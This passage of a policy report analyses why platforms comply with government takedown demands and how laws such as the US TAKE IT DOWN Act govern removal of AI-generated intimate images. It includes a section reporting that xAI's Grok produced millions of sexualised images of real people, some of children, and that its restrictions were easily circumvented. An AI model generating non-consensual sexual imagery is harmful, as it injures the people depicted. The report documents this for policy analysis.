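| X | January to June 2024 | 68% |
| X | July to December 2024 | 85.7% |
| Instagram | 2024 | 79.2% |
| Google, all services | July to December 2024 | 77.5% (telecoms regulator only) |
| Facebook | 2024 | 42% |

Meta publishes no such rate for most countries, and presumably publishes one for Turkey because Turkish law requires reports. Some platforms' Turkish figures can't be compared with their worldwide ones, according to a study by the Turkish free expression group İFÖD, summarised in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Tech giants help Ankara censor online speech on a massive scale*.

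Facebook and Instagram have the same owner and face the same law, but Instagram's compliance rate is nearly twice as high, so legal reach over the company can't explain the difference by itself. Turkey may complain about different content on the two networks, or Meta may care more about keeping Instagram open. The reports don't describe the content, so it isn't clear which explanation is right.

İFÖD considers the threat of throttling a major reason for compliance. It says that some platforms cooperated more with requests for users' information once throttling became a formal penalty. Legal reach would predict such an increase, although this one concerns data, not removals. İFÖD also found that platforms were still removing content under provisions that Turkey's Constitutional Court had struck down. A careful legal check should reject such requests, so either the companies were not checking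 or they thought it safer to comply.

Turkey's 2025 protests offer the closest comparison between companies. X and Meta received orders under the same article of Law 5651 within weeks of each other. X said it objected to orders to block more than 700 accounts, but it blocked hundreds of them, including some with no followers. In March it announced a court challenge to an order from early February, before the protests. When it blocked İmamoğlu's account in May, it published the order and said it would challenge it in court too. Meta took no action on several orders about the protests, and Turkey fined it. Meta said the content was "clearly in the public interest" and did not disclose the size of the fine, according to ABC News' *Meta hit with fines by Turkey after refusing to restrict content*.

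The law and the possible punishments were the same, so something about the companies must explain the difference. X had already become more compliant after Musk bought it. Meta refused to restrict content about protests that newspapers around the world were covering, but around the same time it restricted posts critical of the government and pages linked to feminist groups, LGBTQ people and musicians. Few people abroad would hear about that material. Concern for its reputation could explain Meta's choices, as could its published procedure, which gives extra weight to political speech.

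### Requests without an order

Referrals carry no penalty of their own. Europol, the EU's police agency, has run an Internet Referral Unit for suspected terrorist material since 2015. Israel has a similar office, the Cyber Unit in the State Attorney's Office, which sends many of its requests to Meta. Weeks after the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israeli officials said platforms had complied with more than 90% of the unit's requests since the attack.

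As with Tumblr's rules-based removals, a high rate doesn't prove that Meta removed the posts because the government asked, since Meta's own rules prohibit praise of Hamas. Comparing the results with those of ordinary users' reports of the same posts would show how much a government sender increases the chance of removal.

US courts have been reluctant to treat referrals as coercion. In *O'Handley v. Weber*, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that California officials acted unconstitutionally by flagging posts through Twitter's reporting programme. Cases are harder when the officials who ask for a removal also have power over the company.

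### When persuasion becomes coercion

The First Amendment to the US Constitution lets officials criticise speech and urge others not to carry it, but not threaten a company into suppressing it. This distinction comes from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited the distributors.

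*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied the same rule to a financial regulator. Maria Vullo, who supervised New York's insurers, allegedly told one company that it could avoid liability for unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). She also sent insurers and banks letters advising them to manage the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA, a gun lobby. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion.

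Lower courts had used four factors to tell threats from persuasion: the official's wording and tone, the official's regulatory authority, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court called these helpful but not decisive. It stressed that people feel less free to ignore an official who has more direct power over them. This is the reasoning behind the legal reach explanation, although the Court was describing how a reasonable person would understand a message and did not measure how companies respond.

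In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to sue because they hadn't shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and their injury. It didn't decide whether the officials had coerced anyone.

The ruling requires a plaintiff to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before the platform suppressed that plaintiff's posts on it. The user with the best case, the health activist Jill Hines, fell short partly because Facebook had started restricting her posts before most of its conversations with the White House. The Court found that officials played a role in some decisions but that platforms also had "independent incentives to moderate content".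 By then, jawboning claims had repeatedly failed in the lower courts.

### The immigration apps

The evidence of government pressure is much better for Apple's removal of ICEBlock in October 2025. The iPhone app let people report where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). After Apple removed it, Attorney General Pam Bondi said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app." The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of the app's creator, opens with her statement. Apple also removed several similar apps, including Eyes Up, which collected videos of ICE operations, and Facebook removed a Chicago group called ICE Sightings.

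The creators of Eyes Up and the Chicago group sued separately, and in April 2026 a federal judge in Illinois found that they were likely to win. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes the judge's reasoning in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (2026). Facebook and Apple had both reviewed the material earlier and found that it met their rules, but they changed their minds immediately after officials contacted them. Bondi and Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, publicly took credit. In the same statements, both talked about arrests or prosecutions, which the judge considered a thinly veiled threat.

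Apple told the developer of Eyes Up that law enforcement had supplied "information" and that the app broke its rule against defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. Formally, Apple removed the app for breaking its own rules, but its earlier review shows how it judged the same app before officials intervened.

The comparison is imperfect because a gunman attacked an immigration office in Dallas between Apple's review in August and the removal in October, which could have changed Apple's view of the risks. The right-wing activist Laura Loomer had also publicly complained about the Facebook group. Fear of prosecutors, concern for safety and pressure from the president's supporters were all reasons for removal in the same few weeks.

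The government agreed on 12 November 2026 to a permanent injunction against further censorship of the two projects, according to *VICTORY*, a statement from FIRE, the free speech group that represents their creators. The judge had no power to make Apple or Facebook restore anything. The ICEBlock case was still pending in Washington that month. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*, the government's lawyers say that the developer has not separated the officials' criticism from Apple's own reasons for moderating content, the same argument that succeeded in *Murthy*.

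The *Murthy* dispute was settled in March 2026, when the Justice Department signed a consent decree that bars the Surgeon General and two federal agencies from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them remove protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* notes that officials may still give companies information and say that posts are wrong. The decree covers only Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube, so it would not have protected an app in Apple's store. It also doesn't bind the Attorney General's office, whose lawyers were defending the ICEBlock case at the time. In May the Justice Department (2026) settled *Berenson v. Biden*, another lawsuit over social media censorship.

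Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, have proposed a law that would make it easier to sue over government pressure on platforms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act* (2026) argues that people whom the government silences through such pressure face serious obstacles in court. The bill would let people sue federal officials who coerce, or attempt to coerce, platforms, broadcasters or providers of AI systems, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Endorses Bipartisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning*. Covering attempts could matter most, because a court may then not need to decide whether the company would have removed the post anyway.

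### Public pressure in both directions

Reputational pressure can push a platform to remove content or to keep it, and sometimes both at once. In India, supporters of the ruling party called Twitter a foreign agent after it resisted the 2021 orders, and some moved to Koo. A platform executive told Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra that this pressure made companies feel they had to cooperate more, since "the cost of compliance may seem less than the cost of non-compliance". These users' objections served the government's interest, and its politicians encouraged them.

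Reputation can also give platforms a reason to refuse. Meta's public criticism of the Thai government turned a local order into international news, which Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra think contributed to the government's retreat. The publicity helped Meta and hurt the government. Platforms can't always use publicity this way, because a ruling party may gain votes by fighting a foreign company, which is roughly what happened in India.

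Fear of a government can also lead a platform to keep content up. According to press reports, Meta's policy head in India, Ankhi Das, told staff that punishing ruling-party politicians for hate speech would endanger the company's business. Compliance rates don't measure this kind of deference, because there was no government request.

No case here fully separates concern for reputation from fear of regulation. Among removals, medical misinformation comes closest. The *Murthy* record shows that Facebook had been removing false claims about measles and polio vaccines since 2018, and that YouTube stopped paying channels that promoted anti-vaccine messages in 2019. Both acted before the pandemic and the White House's complaints. Platforms also kept enforcing their COVID-19 rules after the government had wound down its own response. Evidently, these companies did not need pressure from officials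 to remove such posts. But they may still have been trying to head off new laws, and the record does not separately show their advertisers' views or their own beliefs about public health.

Among refusals, Meta's conduct in Turkey offers the closest comparison, because Meta responded differently to orders under the same article of the same law depending on their subject. Researchers would still have to show that the orders about the protests were as legally sound as the ones Meta obeyed. In other cases, public and government pressure occurred together. Banks cut ties with the NRA after a school shooting caused public anger, while their regulator was writing to them about their reputations. Official threats also accompanied the outcry over sexual images made with X's chatbot Grok.

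In August 2026, X promised to show users which agency requested a removal. If X keeps the promise, researchers could better test whether reputation affects compliance, because X's exposure to public criticism will change while the laws and penalties in most countries stay the same. A fall in compliance would suggest that reputation matters. Governments might respond by not sending their most embarrassing requests, so researchers would need to check whether the mix of requests had changed.

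### What interviews and leaks can prove

Interviews are often the only source on private threats. Facebook's documents, for example, would be unlikely to record that employees feared for relatives in the Thai civil service. But interviewees report what they believed, and they remember events differently. A Thai media executive thought that a meeting with Facebook in California in 2020 might have led to the block on Royalist Marketplace, and speculated that a palace aide had arranged it. A former Facebook employee said the palace's pressure came in 2021, over criticism of the vaccine programme, which would be too late to explain a decision made in 2020.

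Company representatives also choose which reasons to give. One platform representative in India told Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra that the company obeyed any request that met the legal criteria and pushed back on the rest. Another executive talked about business opportunities and government contracts. Both explanations could be true of different requests. But the legal explanation reflects best on a company, so an admission that money or fear mattered deserves more weight than a denial.

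Leaked documents are useful because they date from the time of the events. A dated email can show whether an official's complaint came before or after a platform's decision, a sequence the *Murthy* plaintiffs mostly failed to establish. But leakers choose what to release, often out of anger at their employer, and one alarming email doesn't show how many similar requests the company ignored.

Officials' boasts are imperfect evidence of coercion, because politicians like to take credit for things that would have happened anyway. In the Illinois case, the judge could compare the boasts with the companies' earlier reviews, which made the boasts much more convincing. Goldman wonders whether the result would have been different if Bondi and Noem had simply thanked the companies for their help. That would have left the creators with little proof of coercion, even if the private conversations had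 been identical. The cases that become public therefore probably over-represent careless officials.

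## Legal duties to remove AI-generated sexual images

Victims of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) have rarely had a government's power behind their complaints. In the 2024 audit of X, reports that relied on copyright law succeeded and reports that relied on X's own nudity rules failed. Under new laws meant to close that gap, the person in the picture can demand its removal without a court or official reviewing it first. The laws list what the demand must contain, and a regulator can punish a platform that ignores it. If platforms respond mainly to precise demands and credible penalties, these laws should make a large difference.

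### What a US request must contain

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) became law on 19 May 2025. It makes publishing NCII online a federal crime, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. It also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The person in the picture, or someone they have authorised, can then send a written request, which must include:

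- a physical or electronic signature;
- an identification of the picture, with enough information for the platform to find it;
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to confirm this;
- contact details.

The platform must remove the picture as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most. It must also make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies".

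The Act doesn't require victims to provide a court order, a police report or the official ID that X's nudity form demanded. They also don't have to make a declaration under penalty of perjury, as they would in a copyright notice.

The Act's removal section never mentions AI. It applies to "intimate visual depictions", a term from a 2022 law that covers, roughly, exposed genitals, exposed female nipples and sexual acts. The Act also defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable person that was made or altered with software and that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells companies that the removal duty covers digital forgeries. An AI picture that puts a real woman in a bikini probably falls outside the duty, even if it humiliates her. A crude fake that fools nobody is a harder case, because it isn't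 a digital forgery but might still be an intimate visual depiction.

The duty to remove pictures is broader than the criminal offense. To convict somebody of publishing a picture of an adult, prosecutors must show that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The removal section applies whenever a picture shows an identifiable person and was published without that person's consent. A platform may therefore have to remove a newsworthy picture even if posting it was not a crime.

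The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host material from their users, and to those that publish nonconsensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. Email services, broadband providers and sites that mostly choose their own content are exempt. Search engines don't clearly fit the definition, since they don't primarily offer a forum for users' posts.

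The Act also protects a platform from liability for removing a picture in good faith if the facts make it apparent that somebody published it unlawfully, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. In the cost model, this lowers u, the already small risk of legal action from the user.

### Enforcement since May 2026

A platform that fails to "reasonably comply" with the removal duty is treated as if it had broken an FTC rule, and can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. The FTC can also act against non-profit organisations, which are normally outside much of its authority. The removal section doesn't let victims sue the platform, so they depend on the FTC to enforce it.

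The FTC's chairman wrote to 15 large companies in the week before the deadline to remind them of the law. One was Automattic, which runs WordPress.com. WordPress.com still waits for a court judgment before removing an allegedly defamatory post, but it must now remove an intimate picture on the basis of a signed statement. This makes Automattic an unusually good test case. Its lawyers and its commitment to free expression are the same in both situations, so any difference in how often it removes content would mostly reflect the law and the kind of material.

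On 19 May 2026, the day the duty began, the FTC opened a website for complaints about platforms that had ignored valid requests or had no process for receiving them. The next day the FTC (2026) announced warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. It threatened legal action if they didn't comply immediately. According to the FTC's template, staff had "reason to believe" that each site was subject to the Act and had no removal process, but the letter was not a formal finding. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) encouraged victims to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours.

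The FTC doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit under the Act by early December 2026. Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence of how strict the FTC will be. But companies still have no example of what a violation costs or how the FTC counts violations. The FTC also doesn't appear to have published the number of complaints it has received, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether few victims have complained or many have complained and are waiting.

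### A cropped repost

Suppose somebody uses AI to remove the clothes from a woman's holiday photo and posts the result on a social network. At noon on Monday, she sends the platform a valid removal request with a link to the post. The platform has until noon on Wednesday to remove the post. By then, other users have reposted the picture in several forms.

A platform can easily find an unchanged copy of the file by hash matching, which compares short digital fingerprints of files. According to the FTC's guidance, the woman doesn't have to report that copy. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, but a perceptual hash stays similar when pictures look alike, so platforms can also use it to find compressed or slightly resized copies.

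It is less clear whether platforms must search for cropped copies. The Act doesn't define "identical", and Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the meaning of "reasonable efforts" unclear. Read literally, the duty to search for identical copies doesn't cover a cropped one. The FTC tells platforms to remove "duplicate" pictures, which doesn't settle whether crops count, and mentions hashing only as something to consider. A platform that searches only for exact copies could therefore reasonably argue that it had complied.

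The woman can still send a separate request to remove the crop, because it is itself an intimate picture. The platform then has another 48 hours to remove it. If she finds a new crop every two days and the platform takes the full 48 hours each time, some version of the picture will always be online.

The crop may also remove her from the law's protection. The Act requires that a person's "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" appear in connection with the picture, and gives a unique birthmark as an example. A birthmark or tattoo might identify her in a real nude photo even without her face, but software invented this body, so cropping out her head may leave nothing of hers in the picture. A caption with her name would make clear whom the picture was supposed to show, but a name is not obviously a likeness or a distinguishing characteristic.

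Mai, Heine and colleagues compare the law of the United States with that of England and Wales in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (November 2026), and treat identifiability as one of the main unsolved problems. They find that guidance doesn't specify how closely a generated picture must resemble a real person, which features count, or whether software has to reach the same judgement as a human investigator. Resemblance is easiest to establish for face swaps, which contain a real person's face by design. A wholly generated picture may only look somewhat like a real person, and people and face-matching software don't always agree on who resembles whom.

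A woman requesting the removal of an AI-generated sexual picture can give its exact location, and the law can set an exact deadline for taking it down, but neither can define precisely whom the picture shows. A cautious platform would remove it anyway, while a reluctant one could reject the request without clearly breaking the law.

If somebody uploads a removed image again, the platform probably has no duty to block it until the victim sends another request, since the FTC only advises companies to consider technology that stops removed pictures from reappearing. The request also does not bind other platforms. The FTC suggests that companies share hashes with services such as StopNCII.org, which passes them to participating platforms, but this is voluntary. Anyone with the source photo can also generate a new fake, which existing hashes are unlikely to match. Techdirt noted that victims may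 struggle to keep up because they have to request each removal.

### Britain, India and the European Union

Other governments have made different choices about who has to find the pictures and how quickly platforms must act.

| | Who may send the demand | What it must contain | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The person shown, or someone they authorise | Signature, location, good-faith statement, contact details | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation |
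| Britain | Anyone can report, but platforms must also look for the pictures | No fixed form; the duty to remove starts when the platform becomes aware | Reasonable steps to remove, with no number of hours in the 2023 Act as passed | Up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| India | The person shown, or someone acting for them | A complaint that the content appears to show nudity, a sexual act or an impersonation, including a doctored image | 2 hours; previously 24 | Loss of safe harbour |
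| European Union | Anyone | Reasons why the content is illegal, exact location, name and email address, good-faith statement | "Timely" decision; "expeditious" removal | Loss of safe harbour; fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates a platform's whole system and doesn't depend on individual complaints. According to Mai and colleagues, social networks and search services must take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious illegal content, including non-consensual intimate images, and reasonable steps to remove it once they know about it. Ofcom, the regulator, explains these duties in codes and guidance. In June 2025 it proposed that some services should use hash matching to detect intimate images that victims had already reported. In September 2026 it warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures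 against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

Hash matching would help the woman in the example more than a deadline would. She could create a hash of the picture on her own device and submit the hash once, without finding every copy or sending the picture to anybody. Platforms could then block the picture at upload. But how well this works depends on how much alteration the matching tolerates, and a new AI variant would still get through until somebody reported it.

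The British government also announced in February 2026 that it would legislate for a 48-hour removal limit, so the two approaches can be combined. According to Mai and colleagues, Ofcom treats a link to an intimate image much like the image itself, which extends the duty to services that only link to the material.

India's deadlines are much shorter. Its rules for online intermediaries, amended in February 2026, give platforms two hours to act on a person's complaint about sexual images of themselves and three hours to act on a government notice. The rules also require labels on realistic synthetic media, and technical measures to stop AI tools from producing unlawful material, including non-consensual intimate images. A platform that doesn't comply can lose its safe harbour, just as it can over a political post.

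In the European Union, a victim can report an image through the Digital Services Act's general procedure for illegal content. The notice has to explain why the image is illegal, which depends on national law. A 2024 directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalize sharing sexual deepfakes without consent if this is likely to cause serious harm. Until then, the same image can be easier to report as illegal in one member state than in another.

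The law with the most detailed takedown requirements therefore doesn't have the largest penalty. A company with $100 billion in annual revenue could be fined $10 billion in Britain, while the FTC would have to prove more than 188,000 violations to reach the same sum. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but a platform could treat a few fines as a cost of doing business in the US but not in Britain.

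### How much does speed matter?

The best evidence on how long illegal content stays online is *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took the 2024 entries in the EU's public database of moderation decisions for which a platform gave illegality as its reason, and measured the time from each item's posting to the platform's decision. They excluded X because its data looked suspicious.

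The average time online, estimated by fitting a curve to each platform's data, was about 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. Only TikTok had usable figures on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and its 12,271 items also stayed up for about six days on average. The curve assumes that content comes down at a constant rate. With a six-day average, the share still online after t days is e^(−t/6), so 72% of the items would still be up after two days and 31% after a week. Truong and colleagues consider their estimates optimistic, because the curve underestimates how many items stay up for a very long time.

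They then simulated how illegal posts spread among about 10,000 accounts in a network based on Twitter data. If the average post came down within nine hours, the number of illegal posts in users' feeds fell by at least 95% compared with no removal. If it took a day, the number of people who saw illegal posts fell by only about 60%. If it took more than 46 days, removal made almost no difference to the amount of illegal material circulating.

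A deadline starts only when somebody complains, so these results support short deadlines less than they seem to. Platforms reported a median response of less than 24 hours after a notice in 2024, so most of the long delays in the data probably came before anybody had reported the content. Neither a 48-hour nor a two-hour deadline can shorten that period, but hash matching can, at least for known pictures.

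The simulation may also be a poor guide to sexual deepfakes. It assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than others and that people see only what the accounts they follow have shared. A fake nude of a schoolgirl may do most of its harm among a few dozen classmates in one afternoon, before even a fast platform could remove it. But late removal can still help the victim a lot. Techdirt's article points out that victims fear the picture will appear whenever somebody, such as an employer or a new partner, looks them up. The simulation doesn't measure that harm, so its finding that removal after 46 days is futile applies only to the spread of content through feeds.

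The audit covers only the content that platforms label as illegal, which accounts for less than 1% of their decisions. They class the rest as breaches of their own rules. TikTok may remove most NCII much faster under its own rules and label only the difficult cases as illegal. If so, the six-day average would make it look slower than it is.

### What platforms remove without being asked

Complaints appear to account for very little of what platforms do about synthetic media. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) analysed the same database and counted 153 million entries that platforms had filed under that heading between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms had acted on their own initiative in 98% of them, and very few resulted from notices by users and trusted flaggers. Platforms removed the content in about 85% of entries and labelled it in less than 1%.

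Facebook and Instagram filed almost 98% of the entries, so the figures mostly describe Meta. About 2.74 million entries list a source other than the platform's own initiative or "other" notifications, which matches X's total. X may report the source of its decisions differently, in which case the analysis is weak evidence of how X responds to complaints.

The figures don't show how much of this content was sexual, or that a platform removed anything because it was synthetic. An AI-generated scam advertisement is counted the same way as a deepfake nude. Sekwenz also warns that the entries are not unique items of content. Still, the figures make it unlikely that legal notices drive most of Meta's moderation of AI-generated material. Most of it results from the company's own rules and automated systems.

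Notices matter most for the images that detection systems miss, which are unlikely to be random. A detector can recognise nudity but can't determine whether the person agreed to the picture, so on a platform that allows adult content, such as X, a deepfake of a private individual looks much like a legal post until she complains. In one study of AI nudification on the forum 4chan, which Mai and colleagues cite, people who were not celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Journalists will write about a fake nude of a singer but seldom about one of somebody's colleague, so public pressure protects these victims poorly, which is a good argument for a legal duty.

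### The risk of false requests

Critics of the Take It Down Act accept that NCII does serious harm but think the removal process invites abuse. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The text of the Act gives this objection some support, since it has no penalty for false requests and doesn't require the platform to notify the person who posted the picture or let them reply. The FTC's guidance asks platforms to tell the complainant what they decided, but doesn't mention the uploader.

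A stalker could claim to represent an adult performer and have her legal videos removed, and the platform would have 48 hours to work out whether the claim was true. A politician could use the law against a satirical picture, since the removal section has no exception for matters of public concern. Donald Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online than he was.

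Supporters can reply that the law covers a narrow category of content that is fairly easy to recognize. A moderator can see within seconds whether a picture is sexual, and so reject a request to remove an article about corruption. This makes the Act much harder to abuse in this way than defamation or copyright claims, which can target almost any text. A wrongful removal is also usually less harmful than a wrongful refusal, because the uploader loses a post while the victim may lose a job. The objection is strongest for adult performers, sex educators and journalists, whose lawful pictures are most likely to look like violations.

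A penalty for false requests would discourage some abuse, but it could also frighten real victims, who may worry that they can't prove they never consented. European law takes a milder approach and requires platforms to suspend people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices. The United States could also require platforms to tell uploaders why their posts were removed, as the EU does. This wouldn't make requests any harder to send, though some victims would reasonably fear that it would provoke the person who posted the picture.

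How much over-removal to expect depends on enforcement. Suppose that wrongly removing a lawful picture costs a platform $100, as in the earlier invented example, and that each wrongly refused request costs it one $53,088 penalty if the FTC acts. The platform should then remove a picture whenever the chance that the complaint is genuine exceeds a certain threshold:

- If the FTC punishes every wrongful refusal, the threshold is about 0.2%, so the platform should remove practically everything.
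- If it punishes one in 100, the threshold is about 16%.
- If it punishes one in 1,000, the threshold is about 65%, so the platform should leave up some pictures even when it thinks the complaint is probably true.

The same law could therefore cause too much removal or too little. Miers fears too much. Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* is more concerned about too little, because the Act's ambiguities let companies do the minimum needed to avoid FTC action. Because there is no known penalty so far, the threshold for a company that cares only about money may be closer to the bottom of this list than to the top. Large platforms may still remove far more than that, since a reputation for hosting fake nudes could cost them more than the fine.

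Only figures on mistaken decisions could settle the argument, and the Act doesn't require platforms to publish any. It also has no appeal process that would reveal mistaken removals, so even a platform that tried to count them would mainly find those that uploaders reported.

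## AI tools and websites that resist removal demands

The Take It Down Act and similar laws are designed for cases in which a user posts an intimate picture without the subject's consent, the victim finds it, and the platform would rather delete it than risk a penalty. This approach fails when a platform's own AI tool makes the pictures, because the tool can produce new ones faster than victims can report them. It also fails when a site exists to share such pictures, especially if the site has no staff or revenue for a regulator to target.

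### Grok on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter a photo of a real person. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how users needed only a picture and a few words to make images that undressed children or put them in sexual positions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied the first 11 days after X added one-click image editing. It estimated that Grok made three million photorealistic, sexualised pictures in that time, about 65% of its output, and that 23,000 of them showed children. The group counted people in underwear and swimwear as well as nudes, so many of the pictures would probably fall outside the Take It Down Act's removal duty.

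Grok produced three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, or about 190 a minute. If a woman had reported a picture of herself under a 48-hour deadline, Grok could have produced about 550,000 more before X had to remove it. Hash matching would not have helped much, because it finds copies of known pictures and these were new.

X first blamed its users, warning from its Safety account in early January that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January, after days of hostile press coverage, X let only paying subscribers request images from Grok on the network. The British government complained that this turned the abuse into a premium service.

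Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened an investigation under Britain's Online Safety Act. On 14 January X said that its Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that it would block users from creating such pictures in places where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks. The European Commission, which had already ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, opened a formal investigation later in January.

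These restrictions didn't work reliably. The Guardian's reporters soon used the separate Grok app to turn photos of clothed women into videos of them undressing, and were able to post the result on X. When Reuters reporters gave Grok photos of themselves and one another, it sexualised the photos in response to most of their prompts, even when they wrote that the person pictured had not agreed.

Victims also went to court. Five children brought a class action against xAI in California, two Arkansas families sued over pictures of their daughters, and a British member of parliament sued over fake images of herself. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*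 (2026). xAI has also sued users who it says bypassed its safeguards.

Neither Ofcom nor the Commission appears to have fined X over Grok by early December 2026. Ofcom published an update in October, nine months into its investigation. The update also covered X's first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of hate and terrorist content. X was reviewing user reports faster, but Ofcom still doubted how effectively it removed illegal content, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*.

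### Which pressure changed Grok

| What X or xAI did | What had just happened |
|---|---|
| Warned users, early January | Press coverage and complaints |
| Limited image requests on X to subscribers, 9 January | More coverage, and criticism from governments |
| Announced limits on editing photos of real people, 14 January | Two national blocks and Ofcom's investigation |
| Changed Grok's image tools for users in Minnesota, by September | A state law with fines of up to $500,000 per violation took effect |

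Publicity was the first pressure on X and produced the weakest concessions. X gave up nothing by warning users, and the subscriber limit left the tool running. The restrictions of 14 January went further, but X announced them within five days of the blocks and the British investigation, while press coverage continued, so it's impossible to tell from the timing which of these mattered most.

The blocks alone were probably a modest threat. Indonesia and Malaysia cut off Grok but left X online, so X risked much less than it had in Brazil in 2024, when it lost the whole market. The blocks may have mattered more as a warning, since other governments could have copied them or gone on to block X.

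xAI's change to Grok in Minnesota is the best evidence that a formal legal step made a difference. eWeek's *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* reports that xAI had modified its image tools for people there by the time a federal judge considered whether to suspend the state's new law. National publicity can't explain a change limited to one state, since Americans in every state had read the same stories about Grok. The obvious difference is that Minnesota had a law and could collect fines from a company that does business in the United States.

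Minnesota, with under 2% of the country's population, got xAI to restrict its image-editing feature partly because complying was easy. xAI acknowledges that it can switch the feature off selectively, much as a platform geoblocks a post, which suggests it could have done the same elsewhere. But xAI's lawyers read the Minnesota law as covering more than nudes, so the company may have disabled some lawful uses as well. It is unclear how well the changed tool worked.

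Regulators that can impose larger fines have moved more slowly. The EU fined X €120 million in late 2025 for separate breaches but did not accept X's proposed fixes until July 2026, according to Lecourrier.vn's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Vergnolle argues that the Digital Services Act's rules on systemic risk should already have helped to prevent the Grok scandal, and asks whether Europe needs new rules or better enforcement of existing ones. An EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect in the first week of December.

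### Websites that don't take requests

MrDeepfakes, then one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed on 5 May 2025. It said that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn service. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had already promised to sign.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tested whether these two events reduced the sharing of sexual deepfakes on three other sites. They name only 4chan, an anonymous forum, because naming the other two could send them visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes, and Website B is an image site that labels posts by category. The relevant section of each was already larger than MrDeepfakes.

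| Site | Contributors | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| MrDeepfakes | 1,880 | 48,734 |
| Website A, section for fakes and deepfakes | 12,151 | 104,418 |
| Website B, categories for AI images, fakes and celebrities | 10,160 | 359,400 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro counted new posts, new contributors and requests for fakes every week from November 2024 to September 2025. They estimated what would have happened without the two events using a method called synthetic control. The method uses a weighted mix of other pornographic categories that followed a similar trend to the deepfake category before the events, and assumes the trends would have stayed similar without them.

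Suppose the deepfake section's weekly post count had closely matched 60% of one category's count plus 40% of another's. If those categories had 1,000 and 500 posts in a later week, the method would predict 800 deepfake posts. If the section actually had 1,000, the estimated effect would be 200 extra posts. These numbers are invented, but the researchers built their comparisons the same way, using 32 sections of Website A, 68 categories of Website B and 4chan's 13 adult boards.

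Deepfake activity stayed at or above the predicted level on all three sites, and each site had a prolonged and statistically significant rise. The increase came only after the two events on 4chan and Website B, but the numbers of posts and contributors on Website A had started rising before them.

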